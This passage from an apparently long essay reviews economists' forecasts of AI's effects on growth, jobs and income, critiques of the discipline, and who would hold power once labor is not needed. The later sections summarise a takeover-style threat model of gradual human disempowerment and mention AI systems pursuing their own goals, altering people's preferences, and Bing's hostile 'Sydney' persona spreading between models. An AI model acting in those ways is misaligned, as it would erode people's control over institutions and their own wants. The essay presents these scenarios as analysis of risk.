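| 80% range for that growth | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Participation if progress is rapid | 55% | 54% | 55% |

Economists were barely more skeptical of the technology than people who work on AI or AI policy. They differed more about economic growth after rapid AI progress, but even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% a year is far below the 30% discussed in some economic writing on AI.

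Economists expected labor force participation to fall to 55% under rapid AI progress. Aging would lower participation anyway, and they expected 59% in the slow scenario, so AI accounts for about 4 points of the fall, or roughly 10 million people. The median economist's 80% range under rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%. In the economists' combined forecasts, participation had about a one-in-seven chance of falling below 45%.

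In the rapid scenario, economists expected labor's share of income to fall to 45% by 2050 and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Their forecasts imply that the economy would be 25% larger than in their overall forecast, but median household income would be only 7% higher. Without assuming rapid progress, they expected a labor share of 54.3% in 2030. The official figure had already fallen to 53.0% by the third quarter of 2026. However, the survey extrapolated its starting level, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

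Economists forecast large changes, but not labor obsolescence. The median economist expected 6% unemployment twenty years after AI overtakes people at most tasks. Economists thought many people would move into care and service jobs, which would grow from 46% to 57% of the labor force.

Economists' growth forecasts are hard to explain by doubt about AI alone. If the median economist became certain of rapid AI progress, their growth forecast for 2050 would rise from 2.5% to about 3.5%. To forecast growth as high as in models of full automation, they would also have to change their views on how the economy works.

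### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

Economists also disagreed with one another. Karger and colleagues used these disagreements to test Cunningham's 2025 claim that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

For the main questions, each economist gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of forecasts and inferred what that economist expected if progress is slow or moderate. They then combined all the economists' curves into one distribution of outcomes, whose variance is the sum of four parts.

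| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy, given AI's progress | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about the economy, given AI's progress | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI's progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement among economists about AI's progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

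Economists disagree far more about what AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. Most of the spread in their forecasts comes from each economist's own great uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quoted a summary that attributed 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI's capabilities, but this figure also includes each economist's own uncertainty.

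A calculation shows why the last row is small. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising that chance from 7% to 20% increases expected growth by only 0.13 points. By contrast, the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2030 under rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

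The same calculation shows a weakness in the test. If rapid progress meant 30% growth, increasing its probability from 7% to 20% would raise expected growth by about 3.6 percentage points, and disagreement about AI would matter a great deal. The figure in the last row is small partly because economists expect AI to have modest effects, a view Cunningham disputes.

The method can detect disagreement about AI when the expected effects are large. Karger and colleagues give an example with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to add 6 percentage points to growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects it to add 3.6. In this example, disagreement about AI accounts for 11% of the spread and disagreement about the economy accounts for 3%.

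The table covers only sources of disagreement, so it would miss a doubt that all economists share. Economists do doubt that the technology will progress rapidly, and on average they put an 86% chance on slower progress. The forecasts that assume rapid progress remove this doubt, so they are better evidence than the variance that it is not the main reason economists expect modest growth.

The researchers also treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario, so economists who disagreed only about which of the two was more likely appear to disagree about the economy. Judging by the median forecasts, correcting this would add only a percentage point or two to the last row.

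A more serious problem is that people may have pictured different machines when they read the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the description mostly imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than it described. Some economists may have forecast modest growth because they assumed less capable robots than the scenario specified.

A second group of experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The median economist in this group gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey. But under rapid progress, the group forecast the same 55% participation in 2050, and growth of 4.0% instead of 3.5%. This suggests that economists can consider rapid AI progress much more likely without expecting a very different economy. The two groups were different people, though, so the comparison doesn't show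 anyone changing their mind.

### The reasons economists gave

Economists most often attributed their modest growth forecasts to slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. One wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. That economist expected AI to spread faster but still to need years of reorganization and regulatory approval. Another noted that somebody has to build the power plants and robots first.

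They also mentioned an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and weak links where people would still be needed. Some doubted that GDP would record all the gains. If AI makes a medical diagnosis much cheaper, for example, patients benefit but measured spending on diagnosis may fall.

A few economists expected extreme outcomes, but their answers hardly affect a median. One economist's best case for 2050 was 20% growth and "material utopia for all", but he or she also saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe.

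Cunningham has heard people defend their moderate forecasts by saying that AGI could either raise or lower GDP. He replies that if this were the reason, their ranges should be much wider, and their pessimistic forecasts should be worse under rapid progress. But the median economist's 10th-percentile forecast for growth in 2050 is higher under rapid progress (1.0%) than overall (0.4%). This is a good reply to the typical economist in the survey, though not to the few who wrote about catastrophe.

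Another possible explanation, according to Karger and colleagues, is that respondents kept their forecasts too close to historical data because the survey showed charts of it next to each question.

### How long a 20-year lag delays growth

Cunningham argues that growth can't stay normal once AGI arrives, even if adoption is slow. In the example from the last chapter, potential output, which is what the economy could produce if it used AGI fully, doubles every year. Each year the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output, a rate at which halving a fixed gap would take 20 years. If actual and potential output both start at 1, the next ten years look like this.

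| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.38 | 21% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.94 | 56% |
| 7 | 128 | 9.4 | 85% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 70 | 98% |

Growth looks ordinary in the first year. By the tenth, actual output is nearly doubling annually and stays at about 7% of its potential with AGI. That is as much as the economy could have produced about four years earlier, so a 20-year lag in adoption delays explosive growth by only about four years.

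The economists' forecasts make more sense if AI raises potential output once rather than continuously. With the same lag, half of the gain would arrive between 2030 and 2050. Their forecasts imply an economy 25% larger in 2050, so the full gain would be about 50%.

So slow adoption can't be the whole explanation for 3.5% growth. An economist who explains it with a 20-year lag must also believe that machines better than people at most tasks would eventually raise output by only about 50%. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same 50% gain from unlimited cognitive work when the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, but the rapid scenario also includes robots that can do physical work such as plumbing repairs.

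The weakest part of Cunningham's reply is the assumption that the economy always closes the same fraction of the gap. This requires little change while the gap is small, but by the fifth year output would have to grow by more than half in twelve months, with the new buildings, contracts and supply chains that involves. If organizations can change only a certain amount of what they do each year, a larger gap doesn't make them change faster, and growth stays limited however capable AI becomes.

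This is a strong argument about the next several years, and it holds however quickly AI improves. A hospital, for example, would have to retrain its staff and change its procedures before it could rely on AI for most of its work.

The argument is weaker if machines can do every task, as Cunningham assumes. New firms could then use AGI from the start, and existing firms would have to change or lose their customers. Cunningham makes a similar point about regulation. He expects it to hold output below its potential, but also to give people an enormous incentive to get around it. Laws could still slow adoption greatly if governments enforced them.

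### Most tasks are not every task

Cunningham considers the rapid scenario close to AGI, and points out that it describes 2030, leaving another 20 years of progress before 2050. Some respondents didn't expect those 20 years to matter much. One thought AI capabilities would level off at some point, and that the scenarios differed mainly in when that would happen.

The scenario falls short of full automation. AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, but people still set the overall direction, and the description doesn't cover every kind of work. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations and in Korinek and Suh's model, whether workers prosper can depend on the last few tasks left to automate.

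An economist who accepts either model could therefore forecast 55% participation in the rapid scenario and still expect wages to collapse under full automation, which Karger and colleagues did not ask about.

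## Whether the omission is a habit of the discipline

The economists in the survey could say what they expected from very capable AI when asked, but few raise the question in their own work. Some critics, including a few economists, think that training and journals steer the profession away from it. Economists who left out full automation by habit, rather than after weighing the evidence, may not notice when changes in the evidence give them reason to reconsider.

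### What students learn with "labor" and "capital"

Byrnes, who argued that the market for AGI would never reach equilibrium, made the charge most bluntly. In 2025 he wrote that studying economics makes people "dumber" about future AI, though he later said "worse" would have been a better word.

His first example is the pair of words "labor" and "capital". Besides the obvious difference that labor is human and capital isn't, students who learn the words absorb other assumptions, such as that capital can't learn a new job and that nobody can manufacture labor. These assumptions were safe as long as every machine was a tool. They fail for AGI as Byrnes defines it, which could found and run companies, do research, and operate an unfamiliar robot after a little practice.

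| | Injection-molding machine | Worker | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human | No | Yes | No |
| Learns new jobs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can found and run a company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factories can make more | Yes | No | Yes |

An economist who relies on the first row counts AGI as capital and then expects it to behave like the injection-molding machine. Capital has generally made workers more valuable, but that finding comes from machines that couldn't do the workers' jobs. National accounts treat a data center as capital by bookkeeping convention, so the classification is not evidence that data centers will have the same effect.

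Nothing in the mathematics requires this mistake. Hanson counted machine workers as labor in 2001, and Growiec replaced labor and capital with hardware and software. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that Tyler Cowen, an economist the essay criticizes, had described AI as partly more labor, partly more capital and partly higher productivity. So the charge is more about economists' habits of thought than their theory. Byrnes bases it on conversations with economists and on reading what they write about AI, which is thin evidence about a whole profession.

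Byrnes does identify a more specific error. Many economists are confident that economies never double in a year. If AGI would make an economy double in a year, they can conclude either that AGI is impossible or that economies can grow that fast. He thinks many of them draw the first conclusion without noticing the second. Past growth can't justify their choice, because all of it occurred in economies without AGI. He doesn't object to economists who say that AGI would transform the economy but don't expect AGI within a given period.

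### Ten assumptions at 60% each

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made the broader charge that so many models are possible that economists who already favor a conclusion can find assumptions that lead to it, often without realizing they are doing so. An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is choosing what to leave out. For example, Restrepo and Barnett reach very different conclusions about wages, largely because only Barnett assumes that land is scarce.

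Kulveit lists several assumptions that economists rarely state because they have always been true. One is that only people want things for their own sake, but AI systems might own capital and spend it on their own goals. Another is that people's preferences are fairly stable, but a system far more capable than people might change what people want, as parents change what a five-year-old wants. Economists also assume they can count the firms in a market, which would be difficult if AI systems could copy themselves and merge.

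A consideration is crucial, in Kulveit's sense, if it could reverse the result. Suppose an analysis ignores ten of these, and the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right. If the ten are independent, the chance that the usual view is right every time is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. Kulveit concludes that such an analysis has practically no relevance.

The 60% is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance of being right about each consideration is 95%, the chance of being right about all ten is 60%. The chance of being right about all ten is also higher if the considerations are related, as several would be if they all depended on whether AI systems pursue goals of their own. Errors can also cancel out: if each one reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question, the answer is still right whenever the number of errors is even. With ten considerations at 60%,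 the chance of this is almost exactly one half. That is far better than 0.6% but no better than tossing a coin, so Kulveit's conclusion holds if 60% is about right.

One reader asked Kulveit for results that reverse once AI systems can consume goods or change people's preferences. The forecasts of explosive growth and a falling labor share don't seem to reverse. Kulveit replied that the central assumptions were the problem and named two works, Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains and an essay by Trammell on who would own capital. He put the chance of their assumptions holding at roughly one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell. This doesn't fully answer the reader, because an assumption can be unlikely without affecting the result. But it shows that Kulveit objects to more than the omission of full automation, since Trammell's essay assumes full automation.

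Kulveit accepts narrow models if their authors state the assumptions clearly. He objects when a blog post or a politician repeats the conclusion without those assumptions, as people have done with Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of new tasks.

### What journals reward

Akerlof (2020), in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics*, explains how economists can neglect an important subject without anyone deciding to. The discipline rewards "hard" research, which is precise, over "soft" research, so economists avoid important topics that are difficult to treat precisely.

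This explains only part of the omission, because growth and wages under full automation are easy to model precisely. Korinek and Suh's model is as exact as any model of partial automation. Who would own the machines and what governments would do are harder to model precisely, and most models of full automation leave those questions out too.

Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, followed economists hired by the top 35 American departments and found that articles in five leading journals strongly influence who gets tenure, a permanent post. They write that relying on these journals to identify talent "incentivizes careerism over creativity", and that many influential papers appear elsewhere. A young economist who needs two or three such articles within a few years has good reason to make a small change to a familiar model instead of inventing a new one.

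In a comment on Kulveit's essay, Growiec called publishing papers on transformative AI a nightmare. "Reviewers hate unfamiliar setups, journal editors prefer to play it safe," he wrote. He added that small changes to established models are much easier to publish but probably end up irrelevant or misleading. Growiec is not neutral, since the hardware and software model is his own, and reviewers sometimes reject unfamiliar papers because they are bad. But his account fits the fact that most models of full automation have circulated as working papers.

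Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, show how a false belief could survive competition between economists. In their theory, people in senior posts decide who else gets one, and they slightly favor candidates who share their beliefs, much as beetles are more likely to eat the eggs of other species. Each generation then passes on its beliefs, whether or not they are true. The theory could apply just as well to AI safety researchers, who also hire people who think as they do.

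### When words and symbols come apart

Another Nobel laureate, Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, criticized economists for using mathematics to make weak claims look strong. "Mathiness" is his word for a style in which a paper's words don't quite mean what its equations mean. One of his examples is a growth model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott with an input called "location", which has no unit of measurement and which nobody can observe. They assume that a country's supply of location is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether an additional retiree of 70 adds as much location as a child of five.

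In another example, Romer accuses Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll of treating two economies as impossible to tell apart because they grow at the same rate in the long run, although anyone who looked at them on any particular date would see the difference. In a simplified version, one economy has already had a breakthrough and grows 2% a year. The other doesn't grow until it has a breakthrough, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year. The second economy is certain to grow 2% a year eventually, but after 1,000 years there is still a 99.9% chance that it hasn't grown.

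The same caution applies to statements about labor's long-run share of income, because Jones and Tonetti's slow scenarios look alike for decades before they diverge.

Romer's example of good practice is the word "capital", which is awkward for Byrnes. In Robert Solow's growth theory of 1956, it refers to a symbol in the equations, a figure in the national accounts, and machines and buildings that anyone can see. But the word could become less precise as the economy changes. A million dollars of capital might be forklifts, which need drivers, or robots that replace the drivers. An economist who knows only the total can't tell whether the capital raises or lowers the demand for drivers.

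### Fifty-seven articles on climate change

Economists have measured their discipline's neglect of climate change. In *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?* (2019), Oswald and Stern searched nine general economics journals for articles with "climate", "carbon" or "warming" among their key words, then removed irrelevant results by hand. They found 57 articles on climate change out of about 77,000. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the most cited journal in the field, had never published one.

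Other counts also found few articles on climate change. *Economics research and climate change* reports that in 2008 Amanda Goodall found 63 in thirty leading economics journals, published between 1970 and 2006. Rethink Economics' *Economics Journals’ engagement in the planetary emergency* reports that 71% of the top 300 journals gave the subject less than 1% of their articles from 2000 to 2019.

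Oswald and Stern suspect that economists' neglect of climate change is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Economists want to please the colleagues who review their papers, and few of those colleagues write about climate change. An economist who switched to the subject before the others would find fewer sympathetic reviewers, so each has a reason to wait.

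But the count left out specialist journals. Economics Observatory's *How have economists thought about climate change?* (2022) found 1,595 articles on climate change in three journals of environmental and ecological economics. Economists were studying the subject, but mostly publishing where other economists were less likely to see it. By September 2021 the total in the nine general journals had also risen, from 57 to 141. Part of the rise is due to the later search including conference papers. The *American Economic Review*, which published many of them, accounts for 46 of the 84 additional articles. In the other eight journals, the number doubled from 38 to 76.

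Leading economics journals published very little about climate change even though scientists had been measuring it for decades, so the shortage of papers on full automation is poor evidence that it won't happen. That shortage is easier to excuse, though, because climate researchers had temperature records and could estimate how heat affects harvests, while nobody has data from a fully automated economy.

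### Why a careful economist might leave it out

Economists can check a model of partial automation against data on wages, prices and employment, and abandon it if it fails. They cannot yet test a model of full automation this way, so Kulveit's argument that economists can choose assumptions to suit their opinions applies most strongly to these models.

Even the effects of current AI are hard to measure. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a comparison by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, of five ways to measure how exposed a job is to AI. Two use records of what people ask chatbots to do. The other three, which use expert judgments, ChatGPT's own ratings and job advertisements, give systematically higher figures. The five measures differ most for jobs often described as threatened, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. An economist who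 can't yet tell which jobs AI is affecting might reasonably work on that before modeling complete labor obsolescence.

Bold forecasts about machines and work also have a poor record. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* quotes the listing for an old television program about the microprocessor. The listing described driverless tractors and warehouses without staff as having "already arrived", predicted the loss of millions of jobs, and included the question "why is nobody talking about it?" Rebuilding economics around that warning would have been a mistake. But the program was wrong about what the machines of its day could do, so its failure is a reason to check such claims and doesn't justify ignoring what would follow if one were true.

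Governments mostly need advice about partial automation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends better data, job training and trials of wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and their new one. If it covers half, a chair maker who goes from $200 a day to a job at $150 receives $25 a day. This is affordable if most people keep their jobs. But if cheap robots pushed everybody's pay from $200 to $40, the scheme would owe each worker $80 a day, twice their new wage. The policy therefore suits the next few years well, but would need a different source of money under full automation.

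Economists aren't unusual in doubting that AGI is close. A reader told Byrnes that this is the mainstream position almost everywhere in universities. Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes, and said that this essay was just about economists. He did not accept that economists are silent about AGI because they think it is far off. People discuss the climate of 2100 and plan for their grandchildren, he argued, so anyone who really expected AGI within 50 years would have a lot to say about it.

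The survey of forecasters counts against the idea that economics courses are the main cause. If they were, people who work on AI should have forecast growth close to the explosive rates found in models of full automation. Their forecasts were higher than the economists' but still modest. Training might explain some of that difference, but it can't explain why both groups expected so little growth.

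### Economists who took up the subject

Some economists have changed course as AI improved, a few of them early. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that Korinek moved from studying financial crises to studying AI in 2015. The Oman Observer (2026) quotes Ezra Karger, who led the survey of forecasters, as saying, "Economists are certainly taking AI seriously."

In July 2026 Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organized a public statement on AI. Its signers said that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement with more than 200 signatures, including those of 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*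 (2026). The signers included Paul Krugman on the left and Cowen on the right.

Acemoglu signed too. He has called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", but Lichtenberg reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption, as one would expect of someone responding to evidence.

But a signature is weak evidence that economists have changed how they work. The statement warns of large-scale job displacement, which can happen without full automation, and calls for steering AI toward complementing humans. An economist who thinks people will always have valuable work could sign it without changing any of their models. Noah Smith declined to sign, and complained on his blog, Noahpinion, about calls for action that don't specify what to do.

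Furman, another signer, found his colleagues less receptive when the example involved their own kind of work. In October 2026 he told a reporter that, if he still ran the Council of Economic Advisers and had to choose between 20 staff and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". The response was mostly negative, including from friends. Furman blamed himself for choosing such a provocative example, but also worried that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" would stop people from facing them. His colleagues may have had good reasons to disagree, since they know the work and many once did it, but they also had an obvious reason to dislike the conclusion.

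### Telling habit from judgment

The evidence for habit is better for what leading journals publish than for what economists believe. Several further observations could separate the two explanations.

Economists who have made a judgment should be able to state it. Acemoglu and Restrepo stated which economies they were excluding and why, so readers who disagree know what to dispute. The assumption about willingness to work that Korinek and Juelfs found in the algebra of standard models is much harder to notice. Byrnes makes a similar complaint about Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, which assumes that AI will stay close to today's language models. He thinks such an important assumption belongs in the first sentence, though he doesn't object to making it. Kulveit would like modelers to say whether their AI systems are agents, whether they consume, and whether they own capital, which would take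 a paragraph.

A stated limit also lets readers see who revises their estimate when the limit no longer holds. Suppose AI becomes reliable at the harder tasks, such as medical diagnosis, that Acemoglu expected it to do poorly. An economist who then raises Acemoglu's estimate of how many tasks AI will affect is using judgment, while one who keeps the estimate and finds a new reason for it probably started from the conclusion. The critics should accept the same test. If AI came to do nearly all tasks and wages kept rising for decades, Byrnes would have to explain why.

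The lack of data on full automation can't be the whole reason economists leave it out, because they model other situations nobody has observed. Many standard models contain households that live forever, and growth theorists routinely prove results about what happens after infinite time. Economists accept these assumptions because they find them useful.

Growiec's complaint about reviewers would be the easiest to test. A journal could commission two versions of the same result about full automation, one in terms of capital and labor and the other in terms of hardware and software, and send each to a different group of reviewers. If reviewers rated the second version much lower, they would be reacting to the unfamiliar setup, because the result would be the same.

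## The question of who holds power when labor is not needed

In most models of full automation, the owners of machines end up with nearly all income. Everyone else's income then depends on politics, which the models leave out. Some economists and AI researchers worry that people whose work nobody needs would also have little political power, and so no way to insist on a share.

### What the models hold fixed

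Economists who model full automation change what machines can do but usually keep four features of present society: secure property, a government that protects it, people as the only consumers, and stable preferences.

The chapter on comparative advantage described an economy with 100 people, 100 fields and 9,900 robots. If one person owns all the fields, that person collects 500 a day in rent while the other 99 earn 0.05 each, too little to live on. The model includes no way for the 99 to seize a field, or for somebody with armed robots to seize all of them. In reality, owning a field means a land registry lists the owner's name and police and courts will enforce the claim. Governments have sometimes refused to enforce such claims, as communist and colonial governments did when they took land from the people who farmed it.

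As the last chapter explained, AI systems might also spend money on goals of their own or change what people want. Output would still grow even if the money went to projects that benefit nobody. Because economists judge an economy by how well people get what they want, a company that used AI to change its customers' preferences would look successful even if the customers ended up worse off.

These assumptions are reasonable in a study of wages over the next ten years but less safe in a study of full automation, where machines can do every job, including those of police officers and judges.

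### Why a model can leave transfers to politics

Economists often study how much an economy produces separately from who gets it. They can justify this with the second welfare theorem. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Under the theorem, if markets are competitive and certain technical conditions hold, a government can reach any efficient outcome by transferring wealth between people and then letting them trade freely. The transfers must be fixed sums, so that nobody can reduce them by working or investing less.

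In the example, the landowner could pay the 99 workers a total of 14.85 a day, a small part of the rent, to bring each of them up to the 0.20 they need. The payment wouldn't change output, because every field, robot and worker would keep doing the same thing. An economist can therefore report that robots greatly raised people's total income, and leave the decision about the payment to voters.

The theorem shows that the payment is possible, but it gives the landowner no reason to make it. Myerson (2026) raises the same difficulty about new technology in general in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. Economists have long argued that the winners from new technology gain more than the losers lose, but Myerson finds this less persuasive when it is unclear whether the winners will compensate the losers.

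Before the robots came, the 99 workers could have insisted on a transfer by threatening to stop work, because the landowner alone would have produced only 10 a day on the 100 fields instead of 100. Once a robot costs 0.05 a day, the landowner can replace all 99 workers at no extra cost. Full automation makes the transfer easier to afford, but it also takes away the workers' main means of getting it.

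In Restrepo's paper, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of compute, but Restrepo does not examine who would then hold power. The closing pages suggest either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns broadly. Restrepo gives each idea one sentence and does not explain why the owners would agree to it or why a government would force them to.

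A paper about wages and growth can reasonably stop there, but the model makes the missing step harder to fill in. In it, compute eventually does all bottleneck work, and Restrepo's examples of that work include policing and national security. The owners of compute might then also control the machines that enforce their ownership.

Restrepo ends by observing that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". He treats this as a loss of meaning and purpose. Workers would also lose bargaining power, because a strike works only if employers need the strikers' labor.

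### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system planning to take power. Jan Kulveit also made the criticism of economists' unstated assumptions discussed in the last chapter.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if it never holds an election. The researchers think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

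Some history supports their argument. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them for labor, taxes and military service. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where dictatorships invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations.

Competition replaces people with machines, even if nobody wants the overall result. A company whose managers review every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Firms do adopt tools that save money, but how much authority they will hand over to AI is still a guess.

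As governments need people less, they have less reason to serve them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies gains little from educating its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government that relies on them can't treat their families too badly. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both limits. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, people may be unable to use the legal system without AI.

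Losses in one area can spread to others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying against limits on it, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people no longer need wages, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. That is a good reason not to treat a universal income as a complete answer, though most people would still prefer it to a wage of 0.05.

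The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, communities that ruined themselves by following a harmful ideology tended to lose out to others, which limited its spread. AI systems could keep spreading an ideology however badly its human followers fared. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of culture that machines help to spread: Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, later models learned from those posts, and even another company's model would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and companies now usually train their models not to do this.

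Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but no longer steer the economy or the state. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people can't get land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them, much as robots drove up rents in the example. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

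### What oil states can and can't show

The best evidence that governments neglect people they don't need comes from rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income rather than taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the standard early work on these states, a 1987 book edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. Citizens who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the army and the social elite loyal.

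The pattern has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, saving much of its oil revenue in a public fund. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that relying more on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Oil may do the most damage where institutions were already weak, which would be encouraging for established democracies that grow rich from AI.

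Even a government with plenty of oil needs people to serve in its army and run its ministries, and Norway still taxes wages. No country has tested what happens when a government needs almost no people. The comparison with oil states supports the claim that governments can become less accountable when they need people less, but it can't show that accountability would disappear.

Oil states also suggest that people can have income without political power. Several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generous benefits but allow them little say in government. These citizens' situation looks more like relative disempowerment than starvation. The foreign workers who do much of the labor there get neither the benefits nor a say in government, even though the economy depends on them, so being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment.

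The claim that people would fail to stop the process is the least certain part of the argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could easily be wrong, because people who were losing their jobs and their political voice might riot, elect governments hostile to AI or stop buying what AI companies sell. Any of these could slow investment while people still had some power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries which held back would fall behind those that didn't, so a slowdown would need international agreement.

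They also propose ways to measure the process, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Good data on these would help test the argument long before full automation.

### Economists who have asked about power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion, but worries mainly about the people who control AI. He argues that owners of capital have always needed workers, and that capable AI and robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal income. In his view, rich countries built their welfare states to avert the threat of socialist revolution. If that is right, a government that had no reason to fear revolution would have less reason to keep its welfare state.

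Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. The argument leaves out generosity. Some rich people support higher taxes on themselves, and a landowner who receives 500 a day might pay 14.85 out of kindness, though people who depend on kindness can do little if it stops.

*AI's Economic Peril* (Bell and Korinek, 2023) describes a feedback loop that could start much earlier. AI lowers the value of some people's work and increases income inequality. Rich people gain political influence, which leads to policies that increase inequality further. A 2024 summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024), warns that the loop could speed up after a shock such as the sudden displacement of many workers.

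Bell and Korinek's remedies include stronger unions, taxes that don't favor machines over workers, stricter limits on monopoly, and public funding for election campaigns. Unions can help only while employers need workers, so that remedy has to come early. If machines do take most jobs, Bell and Korinek want income distributed in ways that don't require people to work for it. The loop can also work for the better, because policies that strengthen democracy can reduce inequality, which in turn strengthens democracy.

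The best-known recent book by economists on this subject is *Power and Progress* (2023), by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans praised it for examining how power operates, which economists rarely do. Acemoglu and Johnson argue, in Carvalho's summary, that whether new machines raise wages depends on workers' ability to bargain and strike and on whether the machines complement or replace them. But Acemoglu and Johnson did not expect AI to bring "a completely workless future", and their book sets aside this case, in which power would shift most.

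Myerson worries about the middle of the labor market. He distinguishes networkers, who could work from home during the pandemic by exchanging messages and documents, from caretakers, who had to go out and look after things in person. Twentieth-century technology created many jobs for networkers, and this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI is best at networkers' work, so it could let fewer people direct larger organizations, which would shift power even if caretakers' jobs never disappeared.

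### The exchange between Acemoglu and Gans

In early October 2026, Acemoglu posted daily questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans replied to each. Gans (2026) collected the questions and replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*.

AI's developers tell the public that AI will transform every part of life, but the public also hears that its development should be left to experts. Acemoglu finds these claims hard to reconcile in a democratic society. If AI matters even half as much as its developers believe, he argues, citizens should have a say in its direction. He had made a similar complaint in Democracy Paradox's *Daron Acemoglu on Technology and the Struggle for Shared Prosperity* (2023), where he called it "fundamentally anti-democratic" to have a few geniuses design machines that then make better decisions for everybody else.

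Acemoglu was also unconvinced by the case for leaving AI to experts. As he set it out, the case is that polarization has damaged democratic decision-making, that most citizens don't understand AI well enough, that competition between companies and countries will keep its development on a good path, and that today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. He replied that polarization can be overcome and that big decisions sometimes bring a society together.

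Acemoglu also asked whether the danger is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", AI that pursues badly chosen targets, and he favored confining AI to safe uses. Gans agreed that people in AI companies build their own preferences into their systems and that others may not notice. But he objected that confining AI would discourage experiments and leave them to a privileged few. He would rather fix problems after they appear, as societies already do with "people with all their distortions".

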